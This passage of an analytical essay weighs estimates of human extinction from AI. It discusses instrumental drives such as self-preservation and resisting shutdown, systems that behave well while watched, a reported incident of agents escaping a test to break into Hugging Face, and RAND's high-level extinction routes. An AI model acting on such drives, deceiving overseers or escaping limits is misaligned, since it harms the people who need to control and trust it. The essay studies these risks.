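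Experts' estimates are probably harder to shift, because many experts had considered the question before. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might influence AI researchers somewhat, though training in mathematics should limit it. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so a few examples would be unlikely to bring their estimates down to one in millions. But a much smaller effect would still matter. If the researchers' median fell by a factor of ten, it would be 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

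If someone's considered belief is 0.1%, a lapse of judgement can raise their answer a long way but can hardly lower it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an "end-of-scale effect" and notes that people's reluctance to give extreme answers can persist when researchers combine many forecasts. Only one of the seven boxes on the Harvard questionnaire was below 5%, so a person who believed 4% and a person who believed one in a billion had to tick the same one.

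### What naming a cause does

People often judge an event more likely when a question spells out a specific way it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Someone thinking about human extinction in general may not think of AI. If the question mentions AI, they start to imagine how AI might cause extinction, and the danger seems more real.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without giving them a list. Only about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation. But when YouGov asked Americans specifically about AI in 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The polls are only loosely comparable, because they took place at different times and a person can worry about AI but list three other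 dangers first. Still, the gap is so wide that naming AI in the question probably accounts for part of it.

The researchers' 10% may be another example, because "inability to control" names a mechanism that someone reading "AI advances" would have to think of themselves.

Strong unpacking can make the estimates for the named causes add up to more than the total. In the 2008 survey, the medians for extinction from each named cause add up to about 16.6%, compared with 19% for extinction from any cause. This sum leaves out the separate row for nuclear war, which "all wars" already includes. Sandberg and Bostrom listed unpacking among the likely biases but didn't measure it. The sum is weak evidence against strong unpacking, because medians need not add up to the total and participants may have adjusted their total after considering the separate hazards.

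A catalogue names every hazard it covers, so unpacking should inflate all its estimates to some degree. AI's rank among the hazards is therefore more reliable than its percentage. The hazards most likely to be underestimated are those the compiler left out, such as asteroids in the 2008 survey.

### Does skill at forecasting carry over?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's two groups stayed far apart on AI despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

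Events have since settled 38 of the 172 questions. Those about AI include three on scores in standard tests and one on when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
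|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better, although they too thought each result less likely than not. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but within about three years AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

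The other results do not support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, so they had no general habit of underestimating change. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Most importantly, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk.

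Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result for a group made up largely of junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the group saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly close to the actual results. People worried about AI can evidently forecast its progress well, but this doesn't show how dangerous the resulting machines would be.

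If only superintelligence can cause the disaster, correcting a superforecaster's errors about the speed of AI progress would directly raise only their estimate of the chance that someone builds it by 2100. A superforecaster who put that chance at 50% could at most double it, which would raise an estimate of 0.38% for the disaster to 0.76%. Faster progress alone could raise the estimate to the experts' 3% only if the forecaster had started with a chance of arrival below about 13%. Otherwise, the forecaster would also have to decide that superintelligence is more dangerous than they had thought. Rapid progress could cause that change of mind, since it leaves less time for safety work, but scores on reading tests do not measure that effect.

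Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned about this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the tournament began. Forecasters improve through feedback, but feedback about extinction is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including some about how advanced AI has become. Those answers should be more useful for estimating when superintelligence might arrive than how dangerous it would be.

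### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether the numbers have any foundation at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class.
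- **Theory.** Physics helps with asteroids, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government policy.
- **Judgement.** Without cases or a theory, the forecaster makes a guess and asks people to trust it because of a good record on other questions.

They think a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can judge the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give different answers to only one question in a hundred. With a floor of *ε*, their scores under a common scoring rule differ by an average of roughly *ε*² per question, here about 1 in 10,000. Luck affects the scores much more than that, so the number of questions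 needed to tell the forecasters apart grows as 1/*ε*⁴, which is about a hundred million for a 1% floor.

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster could exaggerate every remote danger ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. But a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong loses infinitely many points, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to estimate high.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, put the objection more bluntly after the resignations and warnings of that September. She called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that combining baseless numbers just gives another baseless number. That is too strong as a general rule, because on the tournament questions that have been resolved, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But combining forecasts works by cancelling errors that point in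 different directions. If most forecasters share a bias, the median keeps it, and nobody can check whether they share one about extinction.

### The case for estimating anyway

Governments must divide money and attention among hazards, and one that spends nothing on a hazard has in effect treated it as small, even if nobody estimated the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that setting priorities among existential risks requires numbers. Numbers are also needed when a technology might reduce one risk while increasing another. They reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method, though they recommend more use of structured expert surveys.

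Their review also shows that estimates for hazards other than AI can be very uncertain too. Two sets of researchers calculated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. They used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A rule that excluded AI because its numbers are unreliable might therefore exclude some pandemics too.

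Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting below the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it does not show how large the risk is.

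Their critique therefore undermines a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why very low figures need special care. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the calculation gives one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

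(Analysts can also try to avoid probability altogether, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, promotes other tools for doing so.)

### Mammoths, inventions and recalled cars

One response to Narayanan and Kapoor's first point is to collect imperfect reference classes and see what range they give. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, does this for AI systems with superhuman general abilities. For human extinction within 50 years, the main classes look like this:

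| Reference class | What is counted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | share of other species that die out, such as large mammals after humans arrived | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | chance that such an invention causes extinction | 3.9% |
| Defective products | share of cars, drugs or meat with serious faults | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0.07% |
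| Other suggested causes of extinction | estimates for asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and others | 0.005% |

Combining the classes in different ways gives a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 0.01% and about 17%. The range for AI taking control of the resources people now hold is higher, at 5% to 60%. These benchmarks suggest that AI is more likely to take over much of what people have than to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff notes that such control need not be a catastrophe, since it could in theory leave people better off.

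The estimate in the row for inventions depends mainly on how many past inventions the analyst considers threatening, which is a matter of opinion. No invention has caused human extinction, so the method starts with a neutral assumption and lowers the estimate for each threatening invention. After *n* such inventions, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.5% for a hundred.

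The last row has a different weakness. It includes the Global Challenges Foundation's figures for "infinite impact", which Pamlin and Armstrong offered as placeholders, so part of this benchmark is itself expert guesswork.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges these problems. He calls the work a rough exercise, chose the weights partly by intuition and recommends adjusting the results in light of other arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject most of the classes, since the extinction of animals is not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The exercise is still useful for tracing disagreements. A person who thinks AI resembles a new intelligent species will get a much higher number than one who thinks it resembles an asteroid, and the two can then argue about which comparison fits better.

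### Why 241 language models are not 241 witnesses

Kauk questioned language models from 33 developers in November 2026, asking each model five times. Their answers clustered around 10% and varied only about a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Answers differed less among newer models than among older ones.

Agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent sources, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and will tend to share its mistakes. By a standard formula, *n* estimates whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. The 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent estimates if the correlation were 0.5, and to only about ten even if it were 0.1.

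Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in particular ways, which could make the answers more alike. Kauk's prompt described four possible causes, including "rogue AI", that the original question did not contain, and those descriptions may have had an unpacking effect of their own.

More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, which is harder to explain as simple repetition. A typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) gave an estimate of 7.0%, while one costing $16 gave 13.2%. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their estimates might reflect something about AI that cheaper models miss. They might also have learned more from what worried experts have written. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates hold up when developers leave published forecasts out of the training data, and whether they correlate with the models'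 measured abilities.

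## Why would machines turn on people or escape their control?

Past cases can't show whether 0.38% or 10% is closer to the truth, so the entry on machines depends heavily on the reasoning behind the estimates. For such a disaster to happen, a machine must have some motive to act against people's interests, and people must fail to stop it. The catalogues give two accounts of the motive. In the rebellion story, machines come to resent their makers. In the indifference argument, machines have nothing against people but pursue goals that leave no room for people. These accounts rest on different premises, so a good objection to one often doesn't apply to the other.

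### Rebellion

The rebellion story is the one Posner told about machines that refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species", as MIRI quotes him.

To turn on people or escape their control, a machine must understand its own position, be able to abandon the goals its makers gave it, and care enough about independence to fight for it. The last premise is the hardest to support. People hate taking orders from someone they look down on, but they are social animals with a long evolutionary history of competing for rank, which machines lack.

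In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns against attributing human motives to machines. He cites Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given the alien a man's attraction to women. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less humanlike than an alien, because an alien would have evolved and so would probably care about things like food, injury or its young.

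This reply is a little weaker now than it was in 2012. Bostrom allowed that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models aren't copies of brains, but they learn from large amounts of human writing, including stories about robot revolts, and they can imitate a resentful character quite well. Nobody has shown that such an imitation could become a lasting motive. The rebellion story is therefore possible, but it would be a poor basis for a catalogue entry.

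### Indifference

One of the two claims behind Bostrom's indifference argument is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

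The other claim is the "instrumental convergence thesis". Some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- **Survival.** An agent that is still running can do more for its goal.
- **Keeping its goals.** If its goals change, it will stop working for the present ones.
- **Better thinking.** Knowledge and reasoning improve its decisions.
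- **Better technology.** It can get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **Resources.** Energy, matter and computers are useful for almost anything.

Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals. People use materials that could become computers, and they might switch the machine off. It cooperates with them as long as it expects to get more decimals that way. If it comes to expect more from destroying humanity, it turns on people at once, without any change in its goal.

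A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless it had something better to do or checking had a downside.

An AI could turn on people or escape their control without being conscious or malicious. A chess program defends its king without feeling fear, because defending the king is part of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Developers already train AI systems to carry out complex strategies, whether or not the systems experience anything. The paper also quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking,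 who compared humanity to ants whose hill is flooded for a hydroelectric scheme by engineers who don't hate ants.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing people problems. Russell accepts that it might well understand this, but answers that the problems would matter to the machine only if its goal gave them some weight. Understanding what people want is a skill, whereas caring about it is a goal, and the orthogonality thesis is that a machine can have the skill without the goal.

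### How would a machine get a bad goal?

The orthogonality thesis shows only that a bad goal is possible, which even some sceptics accept. The economist Bryan Caplan, responding on his blog to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). The indifference argument also requires a reason to expect that real developers, who are trying to build useful products, will end up with a machine whose goals conflict with theirs.

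A machine might harm people because they asked it for the wrong thing. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, repeats Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. This kind of mistake looks less likely than it did in 2015, because language models are usually good at working out what people mean.

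The other possibility, that a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended, has become more important. Rendall and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI system for good results, shapes what the system does but leaves its reasons largely unknown. A system that tries to help its users and one that tries to get high marks for helpfulness will behave the same way throughout training. The difference appears only when the second system gets a chance to raise its marks without helping anybody. Testing may not reveal the difference, since the most advanced systems can often tell that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

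### Is a drive for power something people must build in?

Yann LeCun, who ranks AI doom well below nuclear holocaust, has long argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly thought that people who expect clever robots to seize the world were projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

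This is a strong objection to the rebellion story, which depends on those emotions. Russell replies that the objection doesn't address the indifference argument. He argues that a machine will try to avoid being switched off because it can't achieve its objective once it is off, even if no one gave it a wish to live.

Russell goes too far, however, when he writes that machines will have such subgoals whatever objective people give them. Bostrom's thesis is more cautious. His argument about survival applies to goals that extend some way into the future, and a program that translates one page and then stops gains nothing from running tomorrow. He adds that resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors. Intelligence can also become a burden. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

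Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. In a simplified example, a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If its goal ranks all the outcomes in a random order, being switched off ranks first with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). With nine other outcomes, 90% of possible goals favour staying on, and with 99 others, 99% do.

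Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to proofs of this kind, such as the well-known 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The toy example also has two limits. Engineers don't pick goals at random, so they might reliably build machines from the 1% that accept being switched off. And a machine could have a reason to stay on without having a reason to take power from all of humanity.

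The mathematician Alan Turing considered decades ago whether people could turn off a dangerous machine, but he did not put much faith in this remedy, according to Russell. A superintelligence would anticipate the attempt, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. These objections apply only if the machine is already far more capable than its keepers. People could probably still stop a less capable machine, but Rendall and colleagues see a danger there too. If each side expects the other to strike, people may rush to shut the machine down while it rushes to prevent them, even though both would have preferred to cooperate.

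### Carlsmith multiplies six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turned the indifference argument into a chain of premises and gave each one a probability. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably accurately what they could do by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These are the "strategic systems" in the table.

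Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain holds:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building strategic systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
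| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. It covers both extermination and subjugation, because the fifth premise requires only that people permanently lose power.

Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith argued that a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems, though he expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from the end of human control. He left 5% doubt about the last premise, partly because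 machines that took over might conceivably create a good future.

Carlsmith called the estimate unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10% without publishing new probabilities for the six premises.

The first two premises of Carlsmith's argument look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, because AI systems now do original mathematics and companies compete to sell agents that make and carry out plans. If both are certain and the other four keep their original probabilities, the product of all six is 9.9%. Carlsmith also thought developers might have 50 years to learn how to control such systems. If the systems arrive decades earlier, premise 3 becomes more likely. Progress in mathematics is much weaker evidence about premises 4 to 6, where the dispute is about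 how people and institutions respond.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

Multiplying many probabilities together tends to produce a small number. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. People rarely feel sure enough of a single step to assign it 99%, so an author can lower the result by dividing the argument into more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

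Another, subtler mistake is to judge premise 5 from today's world, which leads readers to underestimate its probability. The premise assumes that the first four have already come true. In that world, machines have done a trillion dollars of damage even though developers tested them, regulators had time to act and earlier failures gave warning. Humanity's chances of recovering there are worse than they look from the present.

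Carlsmith knew of both problems. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check, since he already had the longer version in mind. He also argued that refusing to divide the claim is no safer, because readers of a short argument can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

Others object to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks 5% is much too low. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith requires six conditions to hold together for a disaster, whereas Soares thinks any one of several failures would be enough to cause one. If humanity needs five independent things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five go right is only 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster. A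 reader who commented on Carlsmith's *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* made a related point, that a 5% risk of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none.

Soares's approach can mislead in the opposite direction, because an author can make the estimated risk as high as he likes by listing more things that must go right. The number of steps therefore proves little either way, and the argument depends on whether each one is necessary.

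Yoshua Bengio's version combines the two shapes. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers for four probabilities, assuming no important change in regulation:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company could afford.
- *B*: if so, someone deliberately tells one to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
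- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences protect humanity.

The risk is then *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*), where the middle factor is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens. With invented values of 50% for *A*, 20% each for *B* and *C*, and 90% for *D*, the total is 1.8%. But *B* is misuse, which the machine entry excludes. Without *B*, the risk is 1%, so copying the full 1.8% into the machine entry would nearly double that entry's figure.

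### Are the premises too generous?

In 2023 a forecasting company asked a group of superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument. They were more confident than he was about the first three premises, giving them 80%, 90% and 58%. They were far more doubtful about the last three. For serious damage they gave 25% against his 65%, for permanent loss of power 5% against his 40%, and for catastrophe 40% against his 95%. Their overall estimate was 1%. (Their six figures multiply to only 0.2%, because combining people's answers step by step can give a different result from combining their totals.)

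The superforecasters therefore accepted that people would probably build such machines and find them hard to align, but they mostly doubted that the trouble would grow until nobody could stop it. This disagreement is more specific than it appears from the overall figures, and their successful forecasts on other subjects are only of limited help in settling it. Carlsmith replied that he had not found their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions. He changed his estimate only a little.

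He had already raised two doubts himself. The scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he thought such detailed visions usually turn out wrong. He also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried.

The evidence for the individual premises is mixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) examined claims closely related to Carlsmith's. According to Rendall and colleagues, Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. Estimates of 1% and 10% are both consistent with that conclusion.

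### A normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust the survey numbers, expect in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. An invention has little effect until organisations find uses for it and rearrange their work around it, and in dangerous fields regulation and caution slow this down further. They think people will give important powers only to systems that have proved reliable in smaller jobs, and so will have many chances to notice a bad one.

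*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) puts views of AI as a normal technology under a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many human tasks but won't overturn the economic or military order. The opposing "extinction doctrine" holds that AI will become superintelligent before anyone knows how to control it. Supporters of the two doctrines disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether people can keep control of it, so evidence of fast progress addresses only the first disagreement.

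Some early doubts about how fast AI would advance now look weaker. Brundage quotes Bengio's suggestion that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, Bengio shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. But hospitals and factories may adopt AI slowly even if the technology advances quickly, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy.

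Their argument about control depends on small jobs being a fair test for large ones. Ordinary faults, such as poor judgement, will show up in both, but the test is less reliable for a system that behaves well because it is being watched. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system with long-term aims might keep cooperating long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of getting caught. Competition may also weaken the safeguards, because careful developers lose ground to careless ones if caution makes their product slower or less capable.

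Pinker trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with serious risks from AI. Russell replies that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so it gives them no reason to stop. He also notes that the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents happened in those same societies. The accidents support both sides, since safety culture failed to prevent them but people contained the damage.

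The economist Robin Hanson offers another argument for lasting human control. As Brundage reports it, intelligence consists of many separate skills that many people improve in many places, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that one machine will suddenly take over, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that happening. Many systems run by different people could fail at once, and his fifth premise covers their combined effect.

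### The charge of distraction

Some critics argue that talk of extermination draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Bengio's examples of such harm include discrimination and the concentration of wealth and power. He rejects the choice between addressing present and future harms, and favours a single system of regulation, based on human rights, that covers both. Some measures he suggests, such as audits and reporting requirements, could plausibly help with either.

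That answer works where the remedies overlap, but otherwise the critics have a point. A researcher who studies how to control superintelligence is not studying biased hiring software, and a parliament has limited time for debate.

But the charge is about how people should spend their attention, not how likely the disaster is. It could be right even if the risk were 10%, or wrong even if the risk were zero. It is also weaker against a catalogue of global catastrophes than against a newspaper or a ministry, because most present harms, including many serious ones, fall below the catalogue's threshold by definition.

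### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until recently, almost all the evidence about motive and control came from thought experiments and small laboratory tests. A different kind of evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped its limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

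The incident fits the indifference argument much better than the rebellion story, because a system can break rules for a reward without holding a grudge against anyone. It also exposes a gap in the normal-technology view, since it happened during a test and slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented it.

The incident is still weak evidence for a takeover. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task. Breaking rules during a test doesn't show that they would try to gain lasting power or resist being shut down. In Carlsmith's chain, the incident makes premise 3 somewhat more likely, because it shows developers running capable systems they could not keep within limits. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in premise 4.

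In October 2026 METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. This is some reassurance about those models, but not about later ones.

If a model is safe only because it can't do enough damage, a more capable successor may not be safe. Judging a model safe because its capabilities are limited therefore doesn't settle premise 3, which concerns whether developers can make a powerful system safe at all.

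## Could AI kill everyone, and by what means?

METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models depends on how little damage they can do, so it matters how much ability an AI would need to kill everyone. RAND compared hazards in 2024 without giving odds for AI. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by three RAND researchers in May 2025, examines only whether an AI could kill everyone, not why it would want to.

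Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate to kill every human being, rather than only cause civilisation to collapse.

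One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, since the study had only three people looking at three methods. The team's scepticism makes any scenario that survived their scrutiny more credible, but it may also have led them to stop looking too soon. They gave no probability because Vermeer doubted that forecasts such as "0 to 10 percent" help anyone make policy.

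### Nuclear war

RAND considered three ways AI could bring about a nuclear attack, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI could take control without permission if safeguards were weak by then. The team found "no plausible way" for any of these to end in human extinction.

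The main obstacle to killing everyone with nuclear weapons is physical. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. He expects some people would survive and might rebuild.

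But he says "most likely", and not everyone is so confident. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) includes extinction among the possible results of a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes the use of AI in nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk from military AI. It could lead to a terrible war without any AI wanting one. The warning signs would be governments handing more of the launch decision to software, or giving their leaders less time to check an alarm.

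### Engineered pathogens

RAND's team could neither rule out extinction by disease nor say whether it was likely. They thought a sufficiently lethal disease was probably possible, and that the main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

To act in the physical world, an AI would also need human helpers or robots able to do many kinds of work. It would have to keep operating after the disease had killed the people who run its power stations and data centres. The Sociable quotes the team as saying that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

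The finding that such a plan cannot be ruled out is not evidence that it would work, but it does make the hypothesis of human resilience less secure for disease than for bombs. Signs of growing danger would include laboratories that run with little human supervision, robots that can replace skilled workers, and outbreaks that health agencies can't explain. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, which would help regardless of who or what had started the outbreak.

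### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate, in this case to make the planet too hot for people. RAND thinks speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people would move to cooler places, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

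RAND's team called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis. It is the most physically convincing of the three scenarios, because nobody can isolate themselves from the atmosphere, but it also depends least on AI. The team acknowledged that it was unclear what an AI would contribute, since people could in principle do the same thing.

The obstacle is that an AI would have to hide its purpose, its actions and their effects for long enough to finish. Production on that scale needs factories, energy and raw materials, and the gases would build up in the air, where scientists can measure them. Governments that detected unexplained production or a rising concentration could respond by restricting the chemicals, as Vermeer proposes.

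### The last survivors

A disease that killed 99.99% of a population of 8.2 billion would leave 820,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require killing more than 99.99994% of humanity. Getting from 8.2 billion to 5,000 would mean killing nine-tenths of the remaining population slightly more than six times in a row.

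Each reduction is probably harder than the one before, because the people who survive the first attack tend to be the hardest to reach, such as islanders, crews at sea, farmers in remote valleys, and groups with enough stored food to turn visitors away. They know about the danger by then, and they live far apart. The attacker has to keep finding them for years while roads, power lines and communications decay.

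Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that showing AI could cause a worldwide disaster is not enough to show it could cause extinction. Anyone arguing for extinction must also explain why nobody could stop the disaster, why no group would adapt and why the survivors could not recover, with separate evidence for each.

But an attacker might not have to find everyone. RAND's team noted that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even if enough people had survived to rebuild. They also thought an attacker might combine methods, so that no single method had to be as thorough.

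RAND's strict standard for extinction also makes its conclusion less reassuring about extermination by AI. Extermination includes the death of *nearly* all humans, so a disaster that left 820,000 people alive would qualify, but RAND would not count it as extinction.

### Four abilities an exterminator would need

From the three scenarios, RAND derived four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
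- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI missing any one of these four would fail, so people would need to block only one. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already building more autonomous systems and have found that some can scheme.

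AI's need for human maintainers is a large obstacle at present to its killing everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, describes a sceptic who expects superintelligence to arrive before machines can sustain themselves. The sceptic reasons that if such a system destroyed civilisation, it would stop working too, and some humans would outlast it.

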